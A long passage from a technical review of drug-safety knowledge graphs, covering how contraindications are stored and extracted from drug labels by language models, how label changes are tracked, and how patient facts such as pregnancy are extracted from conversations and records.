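A new drug inherits the class's pregnancy restriction as soon as someone adds the edge that makes it a member. Allergies work the same way. A patient allergic to penicillins should not receive the combination amoxicillin/clavulanate, and the program can detect this by following edges from the product to its ingredient amoxicillin and then to the penicillin class. Inheritance causes false blocks when one member lacks a danger that the others share, so the graph also needs a way to cancel an inherited restriction for a single drug.

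The conditions also form a hierarchy. SIDEKICK uses one to find drugs contraindicated in any kind of kidney condition, and returns 184. That search moves from a broad term down to narrower ones, whereas a check on a patient mostly moves up from the patient's specific disease to broader terms, because a restriction on kidney disease in general also applies to someone with a particular form of it.

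### Numerical limits in tables

PharmGraph-Auditor, a prescription checker that Zhu and colleagues presented in March 2026, keeps only some of these facts in a graph. The graph holds interactions, allergies and hierarchies. Tables in an ordinary relational database hold dose rules and other numerical limits, as well as contraindications, because these often combine several conditions such as age and kidney function. A shared identifier links a drug's row to its node in the graph, and every fact in either store has its source text attached. In a reference set that a pharmacist compiled from 100 drug documents, 2,951 of the 3,874 facts (76%) were table records.

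A dose check on metformin, a diabetes drug, starts with a query to the tables in the language SQL. The dots stand for further conditions, such as the patient's age:

```
SELECT * FROM DosageRules WHERE Drug='Metformin' AND ...
```

An allergy check on the same drug goes to the graph, in the query language Cypher. It follows one edge from the drug to its ingredient and another from the ingredient to its class. In simplified form:

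```
MATCH (drug {name: 'Metformin'})-[:HAS_INGREDIENT]->
(x)-[:BELONGS_TO]->(class) RETURN x, class
```

Zhu and colleagues call the division a "theoretical necessity" and justify it by speed. A sorted index lets a table find the rows in a numerical range in a number of steps proportional to $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of rows. They argue that a graph would have to scan all $N$ values, which would be too slow for live use. But a graph follows each edge in constant time, while a table needs a new index search for every step of a hierarchy.

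This argument is weak for a safety check, because the program already knows which drug it is checking and can go straight to that drug's node and compare only the limits attached to it. The reference set has about 30 table records per document. At that rate, 10,000 drugs would have some 300,000 records, and an index would find the right place in about 18 steps. Reading through 30 limits on one drug's node takes about as long, and both times are negligible compared with the time a language model needs to write an answer. A full scan matters only for questions about the whole database, such as which drugs need a lower dose when kidney function falls below 30. Even then, graph databases such as Neo4j can index numerical properties.

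The team's experiments include no timing comparison that could settle the question. Its design also makes the distinction less clear, because the experts who shaped the graph added a general "Constraint" node to represent limits by kidney function, age or weight. Ryzhenko and colleagues instead stored their whole graph in PostgreSQL, a relational database. Their graph has 39 nodes and 37 edges, which is far too small to show anything about speed, but it shows that a graph can be stored as relational tables.

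Convenience and error prevention are better reasons for using tables. A column for minimum age can reject an entry that is not a number, and dose rules have a regular structure that suits columns. Hierarchies of uneven depth, however, are easier to query as a graph. A team that prefers a single store can keep its numerical limits in the graph without making the check noticeably slower.

### A standard format for restrictions

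Whatever the internal design, hospitals and drug databases need a common format if they are to exchange restrictions. HL7, a standards organisation for health data, publishes one as part of its FHIR standard. HL7's *Resource ClinicalUseDefinition* specifies a record for a single indication, contraindication, interaction, side effect or warning. This closely resembles a restriction node. The rule about losartan, aliskiren and diabetes fits into it without loss:

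| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| type | contraindication |
| subject | losartan |
| diseaseSymptomProcedure | diabetes |
| otherTherapy | aliskiren |

A contraindication can also have an "applicability" field, which holds a formula that evaluates to true or false. A designer could use it for a numerical limit such as "eGFR below 30". The standard has no field for a maximum dose.

The current version, Release 5, has fields for what effect an interaction has, how well established it is and how to manage it, but not for how severe it is. HL7's *Detailed Descriptions for the elements in the ClinicalUseDefinition resource*, part of the draft of Release 6, adds fields for severity, the route of the interacting drug and how to manage a contraindication, which are among the details that a plain edge lacks.

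Two systems that share a format may still record the same information differently. HL7 fixes the list of codes for the type of record but gives only example codes for diseases, so two valid records can use different codes for the same condition. Pregnancy can be recorded in the disease field, the patient-group field or the applicability formula, and a program that checks only one of them will miss entries in the others. National bodies narrow these choices with profiles, which are stricter versions of a standard for local use. The New Zealand Medicines Formulary's *Resource Profile* (2026) covers interactions, and fhir.ch's *Resource Profile* (2026) covers indications in Switzerland.

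The draft of Release 6 also clarifies how to read a contraindication that lists several accompanying conditions. Release 5 does not specify whether the patient must have all of them or only one, and HL7 now states that any one is enough. Under this reading, a program that requires all of them would let unsafe drugs through, and contraindications entered with "all" in mind would produce false blocks.

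## Filling the graph from drug labels and keeping it correct

In recent projects, language models fill the graph by turning the text of drug labels into coded facts. They do this fairly well, but in one detailed test they missed about one fact in seven. A fact that was right when extracted can also become wrong when a regulator changes its advice.

### Which parts of the label to read

The first step is to split the label into sections. US labels make this easy because manufacturers supply them as structured files in which each main section has a standard code. In Organon's losartan label, 34066-1 is the code for the boxed warning, 34070-3 for "Contraindications" and 43685-7 for "Warnings and Precautions". A program that reads only section 34070-3 misses the danger to the fetus, which is described in the other two sections. Even a program that looks for warnings can miss the subsection on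 fetal toxicity, because that subsection has only a generic code for "unclassified" text, so the program has to include everything nested under the main heading.

Losartan is a typical case. Rayeed and colleagues searched drug labels for 1,416 contraindications from PrimeKG. They found 2.6% (about 37) in the "Contraindications" sections and 22.9% (about 324) anywhere in the labels.

The search looked for condition names, so it could have missed conditions described in other words. To check this, four annotators read the "Contraindications" section for 50 of the facts that the search had failed to find there. They reached a majority verdict on 49. In 45 cases the condition was absent, in three the section described it in other words, and in one it mentioned only a broader group. The low count is therefore mostly due to how little the section covers.

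That still leaves 77% of the sampled contraindications with no match anywhere in the label. Some are unmatched because the label names a broader condition. Of the three ciprofloxacin contraindications in the sample, the label names one exactly and the other two, including adult-onset myasthenia gravis, only as broader conditions.

This may not explain much of the remainder, though. When Rayeed and colleagues also accepted broader terms in Wikipedia articles, up to two levels above the exact disease, the share of contraindications found rose by only 1.7 points after a correction for chance matches. The effect could be larger for labels, which are much longer than Wikipedia articles. A clinician would have to review the unmatched facts to settle the question.

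Another reason is probably that PrimeKG uses the word "contraindication" loosely. Some of its contraindications appear in drug labels only as side effects. When Rayeed and colleagues counted only formal prohibitions, they found support in the whole labels for just 2.2% of PrimeKG's contraindications. A program should therefore read the whole label but record which section each fact came from, because a sentence from a boxed warning can justify removing a drug, while an item in a list of side effects usually can't.

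Reading more text also produces more false matches. PrimeKG lists Crohn's disease as a contraindication for tretinoin, a skin treatment, but a search for tretinoin's label returns one for a gel that also contains the antibiotic clindamycin. That label mentions inflammatory bowel disease in a warning about clindamycin. For the hormone drug histrelin, the search found "hypertension" only in the phrase "idiopathic intracranial hypertension", a different condition from high blood pressure.

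### From text to coded facts

SIDEKICK, released in February 2026, applies the remaining steps on a large scale. Ashhad and colleagues started with 50,559 US prescription labels. Many were near copies, so the team compared the "Adverse Reactions" sections of labels for the same product and kept one label from each group in which these sections were at least 95% alike. This left 18,500 labels. The method greatly reduces computation, but two labels can list the same side effects and different contraindications. The program also keeps the first label it processes in each group, which may not be the newest.

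The team then dropped sections it considered irrelevant, including "Dosage and Administration", which contains the maximum daily dose in the losartan label. A safeguard that relied on SIDEKICK would need another source for dose limits.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the indications, contraindications and side effects from the remaining text, wherever in the label they appeared. Its instructions were to name each one as briefly as possible without losing accuracy.

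The next step was to map these names to standard vocabularies, so that a program can treat "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as the same condition. A smaller Gemini model first sorted the indications and contraindications into seven categories. Diseases went to MONDO, a vocabulary of diseases, signs and symptoms to the Human Phenotype Ontology, and drugs to RxNorm, the US standard for drug names. For a disease or symptom, the program worked as follows:

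1. It looked for an exact match with a name or synonym in the vocabulary.
2. If there was none, it retrieved the ten terms closest in meaning.
3. It added the parents, children and siblings of these terms and asked Gemini to choose one.
4. It checked that the chosen code existed and belonged to that name, with up to three attempts.

If all of this failed, the program assigned the term to the top node of the vocabulary, which in MONDO is "disease or disorder". This default is dangerous for screening because a check moves up from the patient's disease, and every disease eventually leads to the top node. A single contraindication stored there would block the drug for anyone with any disease, so a screening program has to ignore such entries.

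Under these rules, the graph would not hold any of losartan's three main restrictions in usable form, even if a model extracted them perfectly. The first two concern allergies and pregnancy, and SIDEKICK has no type of contraindication node for either. The third is a ban on taking aliskiren with losartan in patients with diabetes. The drug-matching step strips phrases such as "coadministration with" and searches the rest for drug names, so it would probably record a ban on the combination for all patients.

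Two experts judged 948 of 980 mappings correct (96.7%), but all of these were side effects, so the figure does not measure accuracy for contraindications. The test also did not measure how many facts the model missed in the labels. An automatic check confirmed that each of the graph's 205,683 associations had the required parts and a link to a source document, but a false contraindication with a valid disease code would pass this check.

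### How many facts the models miss

Zhu and colleagues measured the omissions by comparing the output of PharmGraph-Auditor's extraction method with the pharmacist's 3,874 reference facts from 100 drug documents. The method gives the model a schema, a fixed list of the fields and relations it may fill in. A program reads each section's heading and passes the section's text to a model, along with instructions for that type of section, such as dosage, contraindications or interactions. They compared this method with two simpler ones in which the model read the whole document at once.

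| Method | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section by section, with schema | Qwen3-32B | 87.5% | 86.0% | 0.87 |
| Section by section, with schema | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.4% | 86.0% | 0.84 |
| Section by section, with schema | GPT-4o | 82.6% | 84.9% | 0.84 |
| Whole document, with schema and one example | GPT-4o | 80.2% | 77.1% | 0.79 |
| Whole document, no schema | GPT-4o | 83.7% | 48.6% | 0.61 |

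F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

With GPT-4o, precision is about the same with and without a schema, so nearly all the improvement is in recall. Without a list of fields to fill in, the model mostly extracts correct facts but leaves out more than half of what the pharmacist recorded. The schema and the example account for most of the gain, and working section by section adds the rest.

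A schema also keeps the facts consistent. When Alharbi and colleagues let GPT-4 choose its own categories for the medical context of indications, it produced 140, including both "Medical Treatment" and "Medical_treatment". A program searching for one would miss facts stored under the other.

At a recall of about 0.85, between 540 and 585 of the 3,874 facts are missing. Recall is slightly below average for the part of the database that holds contraindications and dose rules, at 82% to 85%, which means four or five missing facts per document. For the part that holds interactions and allergies, recall is 91% to 98%.

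The effect on a single drug is easier to see with a rough calculation. Suppose a drug has $n$ important restrictions and the model finds each with probability 0.85, independently of the others. The chance that the graph has all of them is $0.85^n$, which for five restrictions is

$$0.85^5 \approx 0.44.$$

More than half of such drugs would lack at least one restriction. In reality, the omissions probably cluster in badly organised labels, so more drugs would have all their restrictions and a few would lack several. Either way, a restriction that isn't in the graph can't be triggered, even if the patient facts and the matching are perfect.

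These figures weight every fact equally, so a missing infusion rate lowers recall as much as a missing pregnancy contraindication. Models may well find prominent warnings more reliably than minor details, in which case 0.85 understates recall for the most serious dangers. Recall for each level of severity would be much more useful for judging a safeguard. The three models are also fairly old for late 2026, and newer ones might do better.

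Precision matters too, since between one in eight and one in six extracted facts did not match the pharmacist's. An invented contraindication causes false blocks, and a wrong threshold can cause either false blocks or missed contraindications. If the graph has "below 20" where the label has "below 30", the check wrongly passes a patient whose kidney function is 25.

### Source sentences and the pharmacist's review

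A reviewer can catch such a mistake quickly if the sentence it came from is stored next to it. Zhu and colleagues require this for every fact $f$, in the form

$$\Pi(f) = (\text{document}, \text{section}, \text{source text}).$$

SIDEKICK links each fact only to a whole document. The extraction prompt includes an instruction for Gemini to return the exact line that supports each item, but its answer template has no field for that line. A pharmacist who doubts a SIDEKICK contraindication therefore has to search the label for the supporting text.

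Reviewing every contraindication is a big job but feasible. SIDEKICK has 12,874 of them, so a complete review would take about 215 hours at one minute each. It would take far longer if reviewers didn't have the source sentences. A team with less time could start with boxed warnings and common drugs, where an error would affect the most patients.

This kind of review improves precision but does little for recall, because a reviewer who looks only at extracted facts never sees the omitted ones. Someone has to find those by reading a sample of complete labels, as the pharmacist did for the reference set. It takes less work to have two different models extract the same label and send their disagreements to the pharmacist, but this won't reveal facts that both models miss.

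### Interactions from side-effect reports

Besides labels, the graph can draw interactions from adverse-event reports, in which doctors, patients and companies describe problems that occurred after someone took a drug. TWOSIDES is a database of suspected interactions derived statistically from the FDA's collection of these reports. Such data can reveal dangers that nobody knew about when the drug was approved.

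A common statistic for this purpose is the proportional reporting ratio. For a pair of drugs and one side effect, let $a$ be the number of reports that mention the pair and the side effect, and $b$ the number that mention the pair without it. Let $c$ and $d$ be the same counts for all other reports. Then

$$PRR = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}.$$

Suppose 200 reports mention both drugs and 20 of these involve kidney failure, which is 10%. If kidney failure appears in 2% of all other reports, the ratio is 5. The combination doesn't necessarily make kidney failure five times as likely, because doctors may prescribe the two drugs together mainly to patients whose kidneys are already weak. The reports also leave out everyone who took both drugs without trouble, so they can't show how often the problem occurs.

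A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because doctors avoid combinations they know are dangerous, and a combination that hardly anyone takes will generate few reports. TWOSIDES can suggest interactions for a pharmacist to investigate, but a high ratio alone is a poor reason to remove a drug.

Researchers often use the data less cautiously than that. *IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2026) describes a model that recommends medicines for intensive-care patients and uses TWOSIDES as a source of ingredient interactions. For training, the researchers link two groups of drugs if any ingredient in one interacts with any ingredient in the other. This is tolerable in their system because a link only lowers the model's score for a combination. In a pre-screen, the same link could remove every drug in a group because of one suspect ingredient.

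Fan and colleagues note that commercial drug interaction databases "differ substantially in coverage", and public graphs do too. PrimeKG has about 455 times as many interacting pairs as SIDEKICK has contraindications between drugs, mostly because PrimeKG includes interactions of any severity, while SIDEKICK includes only combinations that labels advise against.

Merging such databases leaves some pairs that appear in only one of them. It is better to keep every pair, with its sources and severity, and let the program block only those that a label or a pharmacist has confirmed as contraindicated. Blocking every pair would produce more false blocks, and keeping only the pairs on which all sources agree would miss more risks.

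### Statins and paracetamol

Even a perfect copy of every label would soon be out of date, because labels change. Statins, the most widely used cholesterol-lowering drugs, were contraindicated in pregnancy from the time the first one was approved in 1987. In July 2021, the FDA (2021) asked manufacturers to remove this contraindication. It had been based on animal studies at high doses, concern that lower cholesterol might harm the fetus, and the view that a short period of treatment did little for the mother.

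Later evidence on birth defects was reassuring. The FDA cites a study that compared 1,152 women who took statins in the first trimester with 886,996 who did not. After adjustment for other risks such as diabetes, the relative risk of malformations was 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.37. The evidence on miscarriage was inconclusive. But the FDA concluded that a ban for all pregnant patients was wrong, because a few have such a high risk of heart attack or stroke that the benefit of statins could outweigh the danger.

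The correct update to the graph is to change the edge between statins and pregnancy from a contraindication to a relative contraindication, with an exception for patients at very high risk. If the edge were deleted, a program would treat statins as unrestricted in pregnancy. The FDA still advises most patients to stop taking statins once they know they are pregnant, and advises against breastfeeding during treatment. If the graph stores the restriction once for the whole class, a single edit corrects it for all seven statins.

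Labels can also lag behind the regulator. The FDA made its request in July 2021, and Sahin (2022) describes the revised class labelling as recent in June 2022. In between, a graph could match a manufacturer's current label and still contradict the regulator. A program that reads only labels would not detect the conflict, so someone also has to follow the regulator's safety announcements.

Paracetamol is harder to record because regulators disagree about it. In September 2025, the FDA announced that it was starting to change the label of acetaminophen (the American name for paracetamol) because some studies had linked its use in pregnancy to autism and ADHD in children. The agency acknowledged that nobody had established a causal relationship. The European Medicines Agency kept its advice that pregnant patients can take paracetamol when they need it, at the lowest effective dose and for the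 shortest possible time.

Neither regulator contraindicates paracetamol in pregnancy, so an edge that bans it would misrepresent both positions. The graph could instead hold a dated entry for each regulator and mark the question as disputed. The program would then leave paracetamol on the list with a note. Removing it could do harm, because fever in pregnancy has risks and the model might suggest ibuprofen instead, which is known to be dangerous for the fetus later in pregnancy.

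### Dates and versions

To handle such changes, the graph has to record where each fact came from and when it applied. For losartan's boxed warning, the entries could look like this:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Organon's losartan label, version 9, effective 20 January 2026 |
| Section | boxed warning, dated 20 June 2025 |
| Source text | the full wording of the warning |
| Period of validity | start date, and an end date once a new rule replaces it |
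| Period in the graph | date of entry, and date of removal or correction |
| Vocabulary | name and release date |
| Extraction and review | model, prompt version, reviewer and date |
| Status | current, replaced or disputed |

A team needs both periods to tell whether a wrongly blocked drug was due to a fault in the data or in the matching. Suppose the team corrects its statin entry in March 2022 and gives the new rule a start date of July 2021. If a patient's statin was blocked in December 2021, the period of validity shows that the old rule was already out of date, and the period in the graph shows that the program was following the data it had at the time.

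The wording of a warning can change even when the advice stays the same. The boxed warning in the 2005 losartan label, FDA's *COZAAR (Losartan Potassium Tablets)*, covers injury to the fetus "during the second and third trimesters". The 2026 boxed warning leaves out the trimesters, which now appear only further down in the label. A program that reads only the box would store the second and third trimesters from the old version and the whole of pregnancy from the new one, even though both versions tell doctors to stop losartan as soon as they detect a pregnancy.

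Section dates can reduce the processing needed for updates. The current losartan label took effect in January 2026, but its boxed warning and "Contraindications" section both date from June 2025, so a program that had already processed those sections could skip them. Comparing the text is safer, because a manufacturer might change the wording without updating the date.

An update also should not delete a fact just because the new extraction lacks it. At a recall of 0.85, the model may have missed it. The program should check whether the stored source sentence is still in the label. If it is, the program should keep the fact. If the sentence is gone or has changed, a pharmacist should review the change.

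Vocabularies also change. Rayeed and colleagues compared PrimeKG's disease codes with the October 2026 release of MONDO and found that only 85.8% of them still existed. A patient record that uses the current codes would not match a contraindication stored under one of the missing codes. Ashhad and colleagues intend to update SIDEKICK once a year, so a new contraindication could take up to a year to appear in it. That is reasonable for a research database, but a safeguard for patients needs a faster way to add urgent warnings.

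## Extracting the patient's facts from a conversation or record

Even a complete, current graph can't protect a pregnant patient from a contraindicated drug if the program hasn't recorded the pregnancy. The program has to extract such facts from what the patient types or what doctors have written over the years. Language models can usually extract plainly stated facts, but they have more trouble with denials, relatives' illnesses and facts that are no longer true. They also can't extract facts that nobody wrote down.

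### GAP's patient graph

GAP, the system that Zhong and colleagues built for recommending medicines in conversation, stores the patient's facts in a small graph. A language model reads each message from the patient and lists the diseases, symptoms and drugs in it. A second call to the model takes each item and fills in its slots, which are questions with a fixed set of answers:

| Item | Slot | Possible answers |
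|---|---|---|
| disease or symptom | state | patient affirms, patient denies, doctor affirms, doctor denies, unknown |
| disease or symptom | past medical history | yes, no, unknown |
| drug | taken | yes, no, unknown |
| drug | effective | yes, no, unknown |
| drug | recommended by doctor | yes, no, unknown |

Patients often add a detail several messages later, so the second call also covers the surrounding messages, or the whole conversation when GAP is recommending drugs. Each answer is a triple $(c, s, v)$ of a medical concept, a slot and a value, such as (asthma, state, patient denies). The program draws an edge from the patient to each concept and from each concept to its values. The patient's sex, age, blood pressure and pregnancy also go into the graph if they come up in the conversation.

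Suppose a woman begins by writing that she is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure. Asked for a reading, she gives 150/95. Over the next few messages she mentions that she had bronchitis last winter, has never had asthma and is taking ibuprofen for her back. She adds that her mother takes losartan. In her last message she asks what she could take for her blood pressure, without mentioning the pregnancy again. The main edges would be:

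| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| patient | pregnancy | 30 weeks |
| patient | blood pressure | 150/95 |
| patient | disease | high blood pressure |
| high blood pressure | state | patient affirms |
| patient | disease | bronchitis |
| bronchitis | past medical history | yes |
| patient | disease | asthma |
| asthma | state | patient denies |
| patient | drug | ibuprofen |
| ibuprofen | taken | yes |
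| mother | drug | losartan |

The patient's pregnancy stays recorded in the graph however long the conversation gets. Before the model answers, GAP converts the graph to text and adds it to the prompt, so the pregnancy appears again with the final question.

A program can still misread this graph. The patient has an edge to asthma even though she doesn't have it, because her denial is stored one step further on. If the program reads only the first edge, it will block labetalol. The slots are also attached to the disease, not the person, so if the mother did have asthma, a single asthma node would hold both "affirms" and "denies". GAP allows for several people in one conversation, so each person needs a separate asthma node. Zhong and colleagues list pregnancy as a field but don't specify whether it includes the week, which matters for restrictions that depend on the trimester.

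The procedure Zhong and colleagues describe can also miss diseases that a patient confirms with a short answer, because the first call looks for diseases only in the patient's messages. If the doctor asks about asthma and the patient types "yes", that message contains no disease name, so the second call has nothing to fill in. The first call should also cover the doctor's questions.

### Thirty failed recommendations

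The main evidence for extracting the patient's facts so carefully is a small error analysis. Zhong and colleagues asked a language model to recommend drugs by reasoning step by step, without GAP's graphs, and randomly picked 30 cases in which its answer had little or no overlap with the reference drugs. Three experts attributed most of the errors to overlooking a fact in the conversation and 30% (nine cases) to a lack of knowledge about drugs. In the rest, the model focused on the wrong complaint, such as an old illness.

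If this split is typical, a perfect drug graph alone would prevent fewer than a third of such failures. Extraction is as important as the graph, because a restriction on losartan in pregnancy has no effect until the program has also identified that the patient is pregnant.

The split is only approximate, though, because there were only thirty cases and the experts judged wrong recommendations in general, not only dangerous ones. They also could not see why the model made a mistake. Zhong and colleagues cite a recommendation of loratadine for itching in pregnancy as an example of an overlooked fact, but a model that took the pregnancy into account but lacked information about the drug's restriction would make the same recommendation. Chen and colleagues' experiment with repeated allergy lists separates these explanations better and suggests that models often overlook facts they could have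 used.

### Denials, relatives and old facts

Extraction can fail even when the model reads every message. These are invented examples of seven common problems:

| Problem | Statement or record | Fact the program stores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I've never had asthma" | asthma | labetalol blocked |
| Relative's condition | "My sister has asthma" | asthma | labetalol blocked |
| Past pregnancy | "My blood pressure was high when I was expecting my son" | pregnant | losartan blocked |
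| Planned or possible pregnancy | "We're trying for a baby" | not pregnant | losartan passes |
| Breastfeeding | "I'm still feeding my two-month-old" | not pregnant | statin passes |
| Over-the-counter drug | "No prescriptions, just something from the supermarket for my back" | no current drugs | interactions with ibuprofen missed |
| Out-of-date record | normal kidney test from three years ago | healthy kidneys | magnesium sulfate passes |

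The screen wrongly blocks a drug when extraction records a condition the patient denied, a relative's condition or a past pregnancy as the patient's current condition. The other four problems cause missed risks, which are harder to notice because no warning appears.

Medical software has long used labels to prevent some of these mistakes. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) covers the usual set: present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional, and belonging to someone other than the patient. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) describes a patient graph with a label of this kind on every edge, and tests it with 400 questions about 43 hospital patients. Overall accuracy improved only when the program also used the labels to choose which edges to retrieve, for instance by leaving out past conditions when a question concerned the present. Likewise, a "denies" label helps a safeguard only if the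 matching step uses it.

A relative's disease is easily mistaken for the patient's. Stinard found that eight of the test's own reference answers assigned the patient a disease from the family-history section.

GAP's list of fields has no place for planned pregnancy or breastfeeding. A better language model would not fix this, so the designer has to add the fields. The program often has to ask about over-the-counter drugs, because many people don't think of a supermarket painkiller as medication. Models don't always ask. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists one case in which a model never asked about other prescriptions, over-the-counter drugs or supplements, and another in which a model suggested antidepressants without asking about drug allergies.

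Old entries in a patient's record also cause errors in practice. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a 32-year-old woman on the combined contraceptive pill whose record showed a pregnancy from five months earlier. The system recommended stopping the pill immediately without checking whether she was still pregnant.

A date would help here. If the record gives week $g_0$ of pregnancy on day $t_0$, then on a later day $t$ the week should be

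$$g(t) = g_0 + \frac{t - t_0}{7}.$$

A woman recorded as 8 weeks pregnant five months ago would now be at about week 30. Once the calculated week is well past 42, the entry can't describe a current pregnancy. Before then, the calculation can't show whether she has had a miscarriage, so someone still has to ask her.

*Safer prescription of drugs* reports a similar problem with PREFASEG, a prescribing alert system in Catalonia. Doctors ignored 66% of its alerts about drugs that can harm a fetus. Some of these alerts may have concerned women who were no longer pregnant but whose records still showed a pregnancy. Others may have been wrong because PREFASEG can't distinguish between trimesters.

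### Accuracy on clinical notes

A test on hospital notes gives a rough idea of how many conditions language models miss. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models whether each of 380 notes showed each of 29 conditions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had the highest F1 score, finding 75.6% of the conditions with a precision of 69.7%. GPT-4 was more precise (83.1%) but found only 60.9%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well do better. The 29 conditions do not include pregnancy, and for some the models had to infer a diagnosis from drugs or test results, which is harder than finding a plain statement in a chat.

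Misses in the extraction and gaps in the graph multiply. If the graph contains 85% of the relevant restrictions, the model finds 76% of the patient's conditions and the two kinds of error are independent, both halves are present in only

$$0.85 \times 0.76 \approx 0.65$$

of cases. The two figures come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how two fairly good components can make a much weaker check.

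Choosing the model with the highest recall isn't enough, because it may also report many false conditions, and each one could block a drug. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, found that the small model Llama 3.2 3B detected 97% of the conditions in hospital notes from Calgary, but only about 40% of the conditions it reported were correct.

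A program that reads a patient's coded diagnoses instead of the notes can miss contraindications. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,582 intensive-care stays. In 29.9% of them, laboratory results revealed an organ problem that was missing from the coded diagnoses, and the patient received a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for it. A program that read only the codes would have had no reason to raise a warning. The 29.9% is not a measure of how many patients doctors endangered, because PrimeKG uses "contraindicated" loosely and the doctors could see the laboratory results.

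### Pregnancy in health records

Pregnancy is often missing from the records that a prescribing check relies on. Houben, Swart and colleagues (2023), in *GPs’ awareness of pregnancy*, linked 140,976 pregnancies in a Dutch birth registry to the records of the women's general practitioners (GPs). All the women had really been pregnant, so the study shows how many pregnancies the GP records contained:

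| Entry in the GP record during the pregnancy | All pregnancies, 2004–2020 | 2020 only |
|---|---|---|
| any sign of pregnancy, including free text | 70% | 77% |
| coded confirmation of pregnancy | 48% | 63% |
| pregnancy entered as a contraindication | 13% | 22% |

Only the contraindication entry triggers an automatic warning when the GP prescribes a drug, and someone has to add that entry separately even if the record already has a code for pregnancy. A language model that read the free text could raise the share of detectable pregnancies from 13% to as much as 70%. The remaining 30% did not appear in the GP's records, partly because Dutch midwives lead pregnancy care and their computer systems have no automatic link to those of the GPs.

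The gaps were larger when GPs prescribed drugs that can cause birth defects. In 4,489 of the pregnancies, GPs prescribed such a drug that the women should have avoided, at least for a time. When the GP first prescribed it, only 13% of the records had a coded confirmation of pregnancy, and 26% had any sign of pregnancy. Some of the women probably did not yet know that they were pregnant, so better records would not have helped them. GPs did seem to act on the information once they had it. Of 1,160 women who received such a drug before the confirmation, only 127 (11%) also received one afterwards.

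Because the study includes only women who were pregnant, it can't show how often a record wrongly lists someone as pregnant. The registry also starts at 16 weeks, so earlier miscarriages are missing.

Most methods for finding pregnancies in health data are unsuitable for a live check because they rely on an outcome, such as a birth, that hasn't happened yet for a woman who is pregnant today. *Identifying pregnancies in routinely collected health data* (Mazzone, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies, 29 of which used methods that work backwards from an outcome to the beginning of the pregnancy. Only four of the studies reported sensitivity (recall), and only two reported specificity, the share of negatives correctly identified. *Identifying Pregnancies in Population‐Based Data Sources* (Limoncella, Girardi and colleagues) describes a newer algorithm that can also find early and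 ongoing pregnancies, which makes it a better starting point.

It is even harder to tell from a record who might become pregnant. *Feasibility study to identify women of childbearing age at risk of pregnancy* tests an algorithm that searches a health database for women who use no contraception. Reviewers checked the medical records of 123 women it had selected and found nothing to contradict the selection in 122. But only eight of the records had any free-text comments. The rest were unlikely to contain evidence against the selection, such as a note that a woman's partner uses condoms.

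### "Not pregnant" and "not recorded"

A missing entry for pregnancy in a record may mean that the patient isn't pregnant or that nobody asked. Stinard points out that OMOP, a research data model, leaves negated conditions out of its table of diagnoses, so the table doesn't distinguish a patient who told her doctor she has no asthma from one whose doctor never asked.

The program therefore needs to record each important fact as "yes", "no" or "unknown". GAP has "unknown" as an answer for diseases and drugs, but it adds a pregnancy edge only if someone mentions pregnancy, so the program must read a missing pregnancy edge as "unknown", not "no". Each value also needs a date, because a woman who was not pregnant in March may be pregnant in June.

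When a fact is unknown, the program can assume that the contraindication applies. It would then treat every woman of childbearing age as pregnant until she said otherwise, which avoids missing a pregnancy but denies losartan to many women who could safely take it. The program can instead leave the drug on the list and add a note such as "pregnancy status not recorded". This works if a doctor or pharmacist reads the note and follows it up, but a patient using a chatbot alone may not understand why it matters.

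Asking is usually better when the patient is there to answer, but a program that asked about every possible fact would soon exhaust anyone's patience. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) notes that few evaluations test whether the missing information could still change the conclusion, which is also a good test for a question. In terms of the screening rule, with $P$ for the patient facts and $C_{safe}$ for the surviving drugs, an unknown fact $x$ is worth asking about if

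$$C_{safe}(P \cup \{x = \text{yes}\}) \neq C_{safe}(P \cup \{x = \text{no}\}).$$

Pregnancy passes this test when losartan is among the candidates. If every candidate is equally suitable in pregnancy, the program can skip the question. The formula leaves out changes from "safe" to "use with monitoring", but designers should count those as differences too.

Some patients don't know the facts needed to check for contraindications. A woman whose period is late, for example, may need a test to find out whether she is pregnant. Until she has the result, the program has to either assume she is pregnant or report that her pregnancy status is unknown.

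Language models do not reliably notice missing information without such a rule. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave the shortened conversations to four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 replies. One found that 52% handled the gap appropriately, for example by asking a question or expressing uncertainty, and the other found 70%. The four models also judged these replies and rated 66% to 84% appropriate, all above the stricter clinician's figure.

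The deletions were crude. Of the 33 different messages behind the sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 were still answerable. When Afrasyab counted only replies to clinical questions with important information missing, the clinicians' figures fell slightly, to 46% and 68%.

### Questions for older patients

*Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes ATLAS, a system that decides what to ask by looking for restrictions that depend on unknown facts. It is designed for older people with several illnesses, who may leave out a condition that makes a drug dangerous. ATLAS records unreported facts as "unknown" and compares the patient's facts with a graph of medical guidelines. It keeps the restrictions that apply, removes those that don't and marks those that depend on a missing fact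 as unresolved. It asks first about the most serious unresolved risk and, if two are equally serious, about the one that affects more decisions. It stops when no answer could change the plan, when it has no useful question left or when it reaches its limit of questions.

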